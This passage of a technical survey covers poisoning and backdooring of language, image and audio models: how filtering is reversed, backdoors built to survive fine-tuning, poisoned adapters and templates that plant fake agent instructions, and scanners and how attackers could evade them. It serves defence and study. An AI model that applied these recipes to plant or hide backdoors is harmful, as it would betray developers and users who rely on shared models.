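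*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues also consider 10,000 steps a small amount of training, and they expect suitable data to be harder to obtain. The test questions and documents they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble.

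If the data removed from a model's training set is easy to get, an attacker can restore the lost capability by fine-tuning the model on that data. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the removed sequences. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model.

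Filtering has other limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful topics, helped with this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together.
- It seems to work for knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply. It therefore does little to protect refusals that don't depend on specialist knowledge.
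- Results depend on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) go beyond filtering the pre-training data by also training the model against the unwanted knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the fifth of the corpus most related to it. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. An attacker then had to fine-tune a model of about 1 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens of medical text before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone.

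This is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pre-training. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model, so the method may do better at commercial scale, though nobody has tested that yet.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences for open-weight models, but recommends combining it with others. For closed models, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a model trained on filtered data and reserving the unfiltered version for trusted users. A company that did this could also limit its fine-tuning service to the filtered model, so that a customer who removed the refusals would have access to fewer harmful capabilities.

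## Poisoned models passed on to other developers

In model poisoning, the attacker publishes an altered model, and the victims are the developers who build on it. By contrast, people who strip the refusals from a model often want to use it themselves.

Poisoning a model gives an attacker more control than poisoning data, where they can't be sure that enough of the poison gets in or that its effect lasts. An attacker who controls the training or the weights can use as much poison as they like, test the backdoor, and publish the model only when the backdoor works. They could make it as persistent as those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments.

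This attack falls between pre-training and fine-tuning because developers build on models that others have trained. An attacker may have tampered with a model by fine-tuning it, but a company that downloads it treats it as pre-trained and fine-tunes it again. The company's own data can be clean, so inspecting that data won't reveal the attack.

| What the attacker publishes | Why a developer might use it | What could help in checking it |
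|---|---|---|
| A base model | It is a free starting point for many products | Very little, as there is no earlier version to compare it with |
| A fine-tuned variant, perhaps under a name that resembles a trusted one | It is better at some task, or has a smaller file | The original model's weights |
| An adapter | It adds a skill to a model the developer already has | Running the model with and without it |
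| A merge of several models | It combines their abilities without further training | The separate models, if the publisher lists them |

An adapter is the easiest of these to remove because it is a separate file, but it is no longer separate once somebody adds its changes to the model's weights and shares the result. The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights, which halves any change that only one of them contains. This may weaken a backdoor, but an attacker who expects it can make the original change larger.

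### Backdoors built to survive the customer's fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked on the attacker's main difficulty, which is that the customer's fine-tuning may erase the backdoor. As explained earlier, a clean training step weakens a backdoor when the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss have a negative dot product. Kurita and colleagues added a penalty for exactly this case, so the attacker minimises

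$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) + \mu \max\big(0,\; -\nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

where μ sets the size of the penalty. The result is a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs as little as possible. The attacker doesn't have the customer's data, but data for a similar task can stand in for it. The team also gave each trigger word the average internal representation of words that the model already associated with the desired answer. The triggers were rare words, so fine-tuning would hardly change them.

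They tested this on BERT, a Google language model that developers fine-tuned to sort texts into categories. The table shows how often the trigger made the fine-tuned model put a text in the attacker's category:

| Task | Clean model | Poisoned, attacker has the customer's data | Poisoned, attacker has only similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing off negative film reviews as positive | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
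| Passing off toxic posts as harmless | 7.3% | 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Passing off spam as ordinary email | 0.4% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because in that test the model's ordinary score for spam detection fell from 99.0 to 68.8, and the customer would have noticed the drop. With film reviews, accuracy without the trigger stayed within a point of the clean model's.

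The customer's training settings also mattered. With larger gradient steps and smaller batches, the attack's success rate on film reviews fell to between 50% and 63%. Kurita and colleagues therefore suggest fine-tuning with steps almost too large for stable training. This reduces accuracy somewhat, however, and the attack still worked 82% to 100% of the time on toxic posts.

### Results on newer language models

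The BERT model classified inputs into two categories, which makes it a much simpler target than a chatbot. The evidence on newer models is mixed. Li and colleagues found that direct weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost much of their effect on modern open-weight ones. SFT on clean data also removed most of the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues had put into finished models.

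An attacker can get a reliable response from a model by changing very little of it. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, in 332 seconds by changing about 0.0002% of them, or roughly 5,600 numbers. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position.

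Eight prompts are far too few to show that the model was otherwise unchanged, and the planted output was only a short marker word. The method also doesn't work on every model. The same kind of edit noticeably disturbed the much smaller GPT-2, and the best recorded attempt on Qwen3-8B scored almost zero on a scale where 1 means the model produced the planted text. Other experiments got models to write text in the format of a request to use a tool, but as Tanveer points out, whether such a request does harm depends on what the surrounding software allows.

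Fine-tuning can be just as cheap. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer. After fine-tuning on ten poisoned examples, an open-weight model reliably wrote code that would let an outsider run commands on the user's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

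Adapters can also carry backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted the same backdoor in 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, nine of them by training an adapter. Their scanner, described below, recovered a working trigger from all 12.

Fine-tuning a poisoned model can itself trigger the attack, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues that *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions. A developer who tested such a model before fine-tuning it would find nothing, so developers have to repeat their tests afterward.

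### Malicious code and altered chat templates

A model usually comes with code and settings, and an attacker can tamper with these without changing the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code as ordinary malware, which existing scanners can look for, but poisoned weights contain no program for those scanners to find.

The documented attacks on people who download models are mostly of the first kind. In May 2026 a copycat of an OpenAI model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), it showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated the number. The script that users had to run to start the model installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency.

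A case from November 2026 fits this category less clearly. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reports that the security firm Malspark scanned over 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones. The attackers had altered the chat template, which is the text that software wraps around each message before the model reads it. In two of the repositories, the template instructed the model to begin every answer with a command that would launch a Trojan hidden at the end of the model file. In the other three, when certain words appeared in a conversation, the template inserted fake instructions for an AI agent to download and run a script.

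To a user, the second version would look exactly like a backdoor with a trigger, but its weights were harmless, and the same model would have behaved normally with a clean template. iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) notes that chatting with the models carrying the Trojan did not infect anyone, because users had to run the command themselves. The 2,807 downloads before Hugging Face removed the files therefore don't show how many people were infected.

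The attackers first published clean files to collect downloads, then changed the template. A developer who keeps using the exact version they checked avoids this trick.

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a criminal or a government harming users through a backdoor trained into a shared language model. This is weak evidence that no such case exists. Malspark's scan looked for hidden programs and suspicious templates, and would have missed a backdoor in the weights.

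### Reconstructing the trigger

Kurita and colleagues proposed a simple search for triggers, which tests every word in the vocabulary and looks for rare ones that strongly push the model's predictions towards one category. It found the triggers in the film-review and toxicity models, but the results for the spam model were less clear. The search can't find a trigger made of several words, and it depends on counting predictions in fixed categories, which a chatbot doesn't have.

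The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues narrows the search by exploiting memorisation. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write freely, under 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces pieces of its fine-tuning data.
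2. It collects strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, the output becomes unusually predictable, and it differs from the normal answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on further questions and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

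Predictability here means low entropy. If a model gives four possible next words a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 1.39. If it gives one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner often didn't need to recover the whole trigger, because part of it could be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

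However, the 41 models all had the same planted sentence, and those the team trained for this task also shared a trigger. They varied in size and training method, but they do not amount to 41 different tests. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, or use a topic as the trigger instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the memorisation step on a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

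### Inspecting weights and activations

Other detection methods examine a model's weights, its outputs, or both. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a suspect model's weights with those in clean models. Tanveer's scanner combines several kinds of evidence from weights and outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) needs only query access, and feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts in the hope of finding the trigger by chance.

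| Method | What it needs or assumes | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files; a fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 36 of 41, and 5 of 6 for insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Model files, and clean fine-tuned models for comparison | All in the main test of training settings | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
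| Tanveer | Model files; the original weights help but are optional | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but it called all 17 "suspicious" |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Only the ability to send prompts | A trigger in 2.16% of attempts; none in one of six models | 2 in 1,185 attempts on clean models |

The two false alarms in the second row came from clean models trained with smaller gradient steps than the rest. An honest supplier's model could therefore be flagged because of an unusual training recipe. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this, but six clean models are too few to be confident in the fix. Tanveer's scanner can support a suspicion that a model is backdoored but can't rule it out, since it gave the fifth backdoored model the same result as every clean one.

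The rates in the last row are for single attempts. If attempts were independent, 200 of them on a clean model would produce at least one false alarm about 29% of the time.

Another way to detect a backdoor is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a test in which a simple classifier used the activations of backdoored models to detect when they were about to misbehave. Its AUROC was above 99%, meaning that it almost always scored a triggered prompt higher than a normal one. The classifier didn't need examples of the trigger. But it can detect a backdoor only when a prompt activates it, so it suits monitoring a model in use better than approving one beforehand.

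*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, using triggers the researchers already knew. The internal features that revealed the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so disabling them may leave the backdoor working.

### Can a scanner work without knowing the attacker's aim?

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that backdoors can't be detected, because a normal model contains countless rules that resemble them. For example, a normal model switches to Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so. The essay concludes that a search for every conditional behaviour would produce too many false alarms, and that a defender must know which behaviour counts as malicious.

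The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues recovers triggers without being given the planted output, but its last step used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. The defender therefore needs some idea of what kind of harm to measure, though not the attacker's exact words. A planted preference for one company's products would require yet another score.

False alarms also matter more as the number of models grows. Suppose a site hosts a million language models, 100 of them with backdoors. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models would report 88 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. The test on 13 clean models is too small to rule out such a rate, because even a scanner with a 5% false alarm rate would flag none of them about half the time.

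A scan is more useful to a company choosing one model, because the company can investigate a single alarm or pick another model. Comparing the file's hash with the one the original developer published takes even less work. This detects changes somebody made to the file after the developer published it, but not a backdoor the developer planted.

### How much companies depend on downloaded models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that these models are already widely used across the economy, but that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came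 from. Replacing it later can take months.

They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Three companies chosen as examples can't show how common this is, and the chairmen are arguing for a policy of building American alternatives. But the difficulty of tracing models doesn't depend on that argument and applies equally to models from other countries.

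The country of origin is also a poor guide to tampering by third parties. A stranger can upload a poisoned variant of an American model as easily as one of a Chinese model. The most relevant of the chairmen's 12 recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. If somebody found a backdoor in a popular model, companies could check the list to see whether they were using that model, though the list itself wouldn't reveal a backdoor. For this to work, the list would have to include adapters and the models combined in any merge, and each developer in the chain would have to pass it on.

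## Attacks on image, audio and multimodal models at each stage

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models, where a person who reads a poisoned example sees all of it. Pictures and recordings are harder to check because an attacker can change a file enough to affect training without people seeing or hearing a difference. Training pictures also come with captions, so an attacker can tamper with either the picture or the caption. Developers often build image and speech systems from parts that other organisations trained, so one bad part can affect many products.

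### Nightshade and the number of pictures per concept

Nightshade poisons training data so that an image generator draws the wrong thing for an ordinary word, such as a cat for "dog". It has no special trigger, so it affects every user whose prompt contains the word. The poisoned data therefore has to outweigh the influence of all the clean pictures of dogs in the training data.

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that training data contains fewer images of a typical concept than people assume. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, over 92% of the nouns in the captions each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images. The word "dragon" was slightly more common, at 0.049%, or about 290,000 images.

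They began with a crude attack that paired pictures of one thing with captions about another. Both people and software can spot these mismatches, so Nightshade disguises them:

1. It picks captions that clearly describe the target concept, such as "dog", together with their real pictures.
2. It has an image generator draw typical examples of a different concept, such as "cat".
3. It alters each dog picture slightly, so that an image model's internal features for it resemble those of a cat picture.

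In the third step, the program looks for a change δ to a picture *x* that minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta) - F(x_a)\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\max\big(0,\; d(\delta) - p\big)$$

Here *F* turns a picture into features, *x*_a is the generated cat, and *d* estimates how visible the change is. The second term penalises the change when *d* exceeds a limit *p*. People still see a dog with a correct caption, but the model learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat.

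The team tested both attacks on one model trained from scratch and on three existing models that they updated with new data. A classifier then judged whether the models' pictures showed the wrong concept:

| Model | Clean training data | Wrong pictures with 1,000 mismatched pairs | Wrong pictures with 200 Nightshade images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small diffusion model | 1 million pairs, from scratch | 92% | 96% |
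| Stable Diffusion 2 | 100,000 new pairs | Over 90% | 87% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100,000 new pairs | Over 90% | 91% |
| DeepFloyd | 100,000 new pairs | Over 90% | 90% |

Unpoisoned models drew the wrong concept less than 8% of the time. Even 50 Nightshade images had a success rate of 70% to 80%.

About 100 images can corrupt a large image generator only when someone is updating an existing model with a modest amount of new data, though people often cite these results without that condition. The three updated models had each been trained on an average of 986,000 clean images per concept, but those images weren't in the new data, so no gradient steps on them counteracted the poison.

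In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed for 90% success rose in a straight line with the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged 2% of it. If the same rule held for a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need far more than 100:

| Concept | Related pictures, as a share of the dataset | Related pictures | Poisoned pictures needed at 2% |
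|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,440 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

These totals are rough because they are extrapolated from a much smaller model. But they show a real difference from the text backdoors that needed about 250 documents regardless of corpus size. Clean pictures of dragons counteract Nightshade's poison, but clean text does little to counteract a backdoor because it almost never contains the trigger.

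The damage spreads to related words. With 100 poisoned images, Stable Diffusion XL drew the wrong thing 85% of the time for the poisoned concept, 76% for the most closely related concepts and 5% for distant ones, so a user can't avoid the problem by writing "puppy" instead of "dog". Poisoning 250 concepts at once, with 100 images each, made the model draw noticeably worse pictures of everything. That took 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, a much larger share than a few protesters could supply.

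### Can developers remove the poison?

Developers already filter training images by how well they match their captions. In tests by Shan and colleagues, such a filter caught 89% of the crude mismatched pairs but only 47% of Nightshade images, at a setting that also rejected 10% of clean data. Even after training on another 200,000 clean images, a model poisoned with 500 images still generated the wrong concept 84% of the time.

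Another option is to discard the original captions and have a model write new ones. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) examined how 13 image generators got their captions. Since OpenAI's DALL-E 3, every model whose developers describe their captioning has used model-written captions. Recaptioning undoes crude mislabelling because the new caption describes what is in the picture, but it barely affects Nightshade, which needs correct captions.

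Wu and colleagues also found that machine captioning creates a new weakness. They altered pictures so that a captioning model would mislabel them, for example by describing a statue as a cat. The captioner itself then adds the false label to the training data. The attack worked on between 71% and 93% of altered pictures across the three open captioning models they tried. A version that doesn't require seeing the captioner's weights succeeded over 73% of the time against commercial services from Google and Microsoft.

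They then fine-tuned three image generators on 12,500 pairs, a quarter of them poisoned, to corrupt 25 concepts. The models failed to draw the requested concept 94% to 99% of the time. The team used only pictures that had fooled the captioner, so a real attacker would have to plant more pictures than this. One model trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, failed 97% of the time.

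*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against Nightshade's durability. Anyone can download Nightshade and run it on their own images to produce as many examples as they need to train a detector. In the test, LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, with no false alarms on clean ones. It also estimates the change Nightshade made to an image and removes it.

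Removing Nightshade's changes to a picture matters more than detecting them. Shan and colleagues had argued that even a perfect detector would serve artists, because developers would throw out the marked pictures, which the artists never wanted in the training data. But a developer who can clean a picture doesn't need to throw it out. New versions of Nightshade might evade LightShed, but they can't protect copies of pictures that people have already downloaded.

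### Backdoors in the text encoders of image generators

An image generator includes at least one text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide image generation. *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) introduced the first backdoors in these encoders. This is model poisoning, because the attacker is a supplier who publishes an altered encoder.

The attacker trains a copy of the encoder, *E*_s, against the untouched original, *E*_t. For an ordinary prompt *v*, the copy should give the same output as the original. For a prompt containing the trigger, written *v*⁺, it should give the output that the original gives for the attacker's chosen prompt *y*:

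$$L = -\cos\big(E_s(v),\,E_t(v)\big) - \beta\,\cos\big(E_s(v^{+}),\,E_t(y)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Suppose β is 0.9 and the triggered prompt starts with a cosine of 0.3 to the attacker's prompt. The loss is then −1 − 0.27, or −1.27, and training can lower it to −1.9 without changing the encoder's response to ordinary prompts. The attacker does not change the part of the model that draws the image from the encoder's output.

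Newer generators have several text encoders, but an attacker may not need to poison all of them. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) poisoned every combination of the three encoders in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that a small subset often worked as well as all three. Which subset worked depended on whether the attacker wanted to change the whole picture, an object, the style or an action. Adapters with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders were enough for the attack.

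The trigger still has to get into a user's prompt. Users often copy prompts from strangers, and tools that rewrite prompts could insert the trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests a defence against five attacks whose triggers range from an invisible character to an ordinary two-word phrase. Stripping unusual characters from prompts would disable an invisible trigger but not an ordinary phrase.

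There is much less evidence that an outsider could plant such a backdoor through pre-training data. Shan and colleagues mention an earlier attack on diffusion models that required poisoning half the dataset.

### Logos, preferences and adapters

People who fine-tune an image generator often download a ready-made set of pictures. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a set can make the model add a company's logo to the pictures it generates. The attack uses software to blend the logo into existing pictures, for instance on a backpack or a wall, and leaves the captions unchanged. Because no caption mentions the logo, the model can't associate it with any word and learns to add it to pictures in general.

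They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on two datasets and asked for pictures with prompts that didn't mention a logo. The results are averages over eight invented logos:

| Share of fine-tuning pictures with the logo | Logo appears, general high-quality dataset | Logo appears, tarot-card dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

These are very high poison rates, but the attacker in this scenario publishes the whole dataset and can put the logo in every picture. A narrower attack needs a much lower rate. When the logo appeared only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the dataset put it in 48.5% of the generated test pictures.

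The poisoned models followed prompts about as well as clean ones, and neither people nor GPT-4o rejected many of the altered training pictures. Each picture looks normal by itself, and only the repeated logo reveals the attack. GPT-4o could pick out the logo when the team asked it about several pictures together. They didn't develop this into a practical filter, because running a large model on so many pictures at once takes a lot of compute. The logo can also spread without the attacker's help, since models trained on a poisoned model's pictures learned to draw it too.

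Image generators also go through preference training. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) poisons this step by altering the preferred picture in a pair so that its features resemble something the prompt didn't ask for. One filter for finding these pairs had an AUROC of 0.81, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean pairs, it caught only 6.4% of the poisoned ones.

An attacker who publishes an adapter needs no access to anyone's data. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) made poisoned versions of popular image adapters. Some added propaganda to pictures on ordinary topics, and others produced sexual or otherwise harmful images when a user typed a secret key. The attacks worked nearly 100% of the time, and neither of the two sharing sites in the study detected them. The researchers say the sites check an adapter's preview pictures but have no tools for finding malicious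 behaviour in its weights.

These backdoors still worked almost every time after more than five adapter merges and on different base models, because the researchers had trained them to withstand such changes. A user who merges a poisoned adapter and shares the result therefore passes the backdoor on without knowing it.

### Is Glaze an attack or a defence?

Glaze also alters pictures to interfere with training, but artists use it on their own work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Glaze* how someone can download about 20 pictures by an artist, fine-tune a generator on them in under 20 minutes, and then produce new pictures in that artist's style. Glaze makes small changes that move each picture's features towards a different style, so the fine-tuned model learns that style instead of the artist's.

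Glaze works by data poisoning. The artist alters training examples to change what a model learns, and anyone who fine-tunes on them gets a model that fails at its purpose. This happens to a client who has the artist's permission as well as to a forger, so a fine-tuning service would have good reason to screen for altered pictures.

The argument for calling it a defence is that artists change only their own pictures, as a photographer does when watermarking a print, and the change affects only people who choose to train on those pictures. The Glaze paper calls copying the style an "attack" and treats the person fine-tuning the model as the attacker.

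Both descriptions are accurate, because one concerns the method and the other who is entitled to use the pictures. A threat model should therefore state whose system it is meant to protect. Nightshade is harder to describe as purely defensive, because it corrupts the base model for every user, including people who have never tried to copy anyone, and can damage the styles of other artists. Its developers intend it as a deterrent against companies that ignore requests not to collect an artist's work.

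In the Glaze developers' own study, 93% of the artists surveyed rated its protection as successful. The figure was 87.2% when three-quarters of an artist's pictures were already online without that protection.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got much worse results for Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures from each of ten artists. For ten prompts per artist, five people compared the model's picture with one from a model trained on unprotected art. They would prefer the picture from the model trained on protected art half the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

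With Glaze, people preferred the picture from protected art about 30% of the time, even though the researchers had not tried to get around the tool and had only used a different fine-tuning program from the one its developers tested. After the researchers processed the pictures with standard image software, the median preference rate rose above 40% for all three tools. The judges were crowd workers. Artists might have noticed more differences, but their customers are often not artists.

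Hönig and colleagues argue that the weakness is fundamental:

1. An artist has to publish the protected picture before the copier chooses a method.
2. Copies of the picture stay in circulation, and the artist can't update them.
3. The protection must therefore withstand every method that anyone develops later.

This is a strong argument against relying on such tools for lasting protection, but a weaker one against using them at all, since even a partial obstacle might deter some casual copiers. The researchers would reply that getting past it takes only free, ordinary software. Artists who believe the tools keep their work safe may also publish more of it.

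After seeing the results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, which defends against these specific methods. *BlurGuard* (2025) found that common clean-up tools readily defeated the earlier protections it tested but not its own, which is meant to stop people from editing a picture with AI rather than from fine-tuning on it. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) addresses fine-tuning. In a test on faces, its method did modestly better than an older one, lowering the similarity between generated faces and the real person to 0.55, compared with 0.59. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out that artists must still design their changes around one model, while the copier can use another.

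Artists have not lost interest. By mid-2025 people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

### Poisoning image encoders during pre-training

Contrastive training teaches an image encoder to match pictures with their captions, which usually come from the web. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis showed how an attacker can exploit this. To plant a backdoor, the attacker puts a small patch on pictures of many different things and gives them all captions about one thing, such as aeroplanes.

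To see why this works, take a batch with only two captions and a temperature τ of 0.1. A patched photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.1 to its false caption about an aeroplane and 0.4 to another picture's caption about a dog. The model gives the false caption a probability of

$$\frac{e^{0.1/0.1}}{e^{0.1/0.1}+e^{0.4/0.1}} \approx 0.05$$

so the loss is about 3.0. Raising the similarity to the false caption to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.3. The patch is the only thing that the poisoned pictures have in common, so the easiest way to lower the loss on all of them is to treat the patch as a sign of an aeroplane.

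Carlini and Terzis trained models on datasets of 3 million and 15 million captioned pictures, and the poisoned models' ordinary accuracy was not significantly lower than the clean models'. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that these backdoors have a high success rate when 0.01% of the data is poisoned (300 pictures out of 3 million). Classifiers trained on fixed categories usually need a much larger share of poisoned data.

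Those experiments assumed that the attacker could write the captions. The LAION-400M experiment from the section on pre-training data succeeded without that assumption and on far more images. LAION-400M is about as large as the dataset OpenAI used for CLIP, so this experiment is the best evidence for any model in this section that poisoning pre-training data works at a realistic scale. Checking the images isn't enough, because attackers can also poison only the text, as *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) does.

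Across 19 attack set-ups, the *TraceGuard* filter caught an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4% of clean ones. The best earlier filter caught 46.9% and wrongly removed 23.0%. If *TraceGuard*'s rates held for LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned pictures, about 16 of those would remain and the filter would also remove 21.5 million clean pairs, a loss that a developer with plenty of data might accept.

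Defences that change the training itself can reduce a model's ordinary performance far more. Against one attack, a method called RoCLIP reduced the attacker's success by 20.8 percentage points but also reduced ordinary performance by 59.0 points. *TraceGuard* reduced the attacker's success by nearly as much and ordinary performance by only 0.5 points.

### How a poisoned encoder affects later models

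Developers rarely use an image encoder by itself. They put other networks on top of it, such as the language model in LLaVA, and these networks receive only the encoder's output. Let *h* be the encoder and *g* everything built on it. If a poisoned encoder gives a triggered picture *x*′ the same output as some other picture *z*, then

$$h(x') = h(z) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; g(h(x')) = g(h(z)) \quad \text{for every } g$$

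If the encoder gives a picture of a dog with a patch the same representation as a picture of an aeroplane, the later model *g* must treat the two alike. A chatbot will describe the dog picture as an aeroplane, and a search engine will file it under aircraft. Fine-tuning *g* on clean data can't fix this, because the encoder has already discarded the information that distinguishes the pictures.

In practice the two outputs are similar but not identical, which leaves a small difference that later training can use. The fault may also weaken if the developer fine-tunes the encoder, though LLaVA's developers kept their encoder's weights fixed throughout. A second, clean encoder can supply the missing information, though the results on Stable Diffusion 3 show that extra encoders don't guarantee safety.

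A single poisoned encoder can affect several models because developers reuse encoders. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and 3 all include the same CLIP text encoder. A captioning model can spread faults in a similar way, because several image generators may be trained on its captions.

### Poisoned examples in visual instruction tuning

An attacker who can't tamper with the encoder may still be able to poison the examples that teach a model to talk about images. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack of this kind that needs no trigger and affects the model's answers to ordinary questions. In one version, the model mistakes one thing for another, such as Donald Trump for Joe Biden. In the other, it gives persuasive but misleading descriptions, such as presenting junk food as healthy.

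The poison works much like Nightshade's. To make the model mistake Trump for Biden, the attacker takes a picture of Biden with a correct description and changes the picture slightly, so that the encoder's output resembles its output for a picture of Trump. The model learns to describe that output as Biden, and later describes real photos of Trump the same way. As *Shadowcast* points out, a person can find poison in text data by reading it, but here the picture and the text match.

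Researchers have gone well beyond this first example. *TraceGuard* includes nine attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. The experiments still use open models and data that the researchers poisoned themselves, so they show what a malicious dataset could do but not how likely a developer is to use one.

### Speech and music

Research on poisoned audio mostly concerns models that recognise or classify speech, not models that generate it. *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning* (2026) mixes a very quiet synthetic sound into some training recordings and labels them all with the same emotion, so that the trained model will predict that emotion whenever the sound is present. *SPBA* (2025) attacks speech classifiers using a speech generator that can imitate a particular voice or emotion. Neither attack's trigger would appear in a transcript, so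 a developer who checked only the text would miss it.

*Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) comes closest to studying a generative model. It examines systems that take in speech and produce text, using an audio encoder, a language model and a layer connecting them. In the speech-recognition part of the main experiment, each training recording had a 5% chance of being paired with a fixed malicious sentence instead of its real transcript. The backdoor had to work on one task while the system behaved normally on the others. The researchers then trained each component on clean or poisoned data, or froze it, to find which ones carried the backdoor. This design is also useful for image systems, because developers can use it to identify which part to replace.

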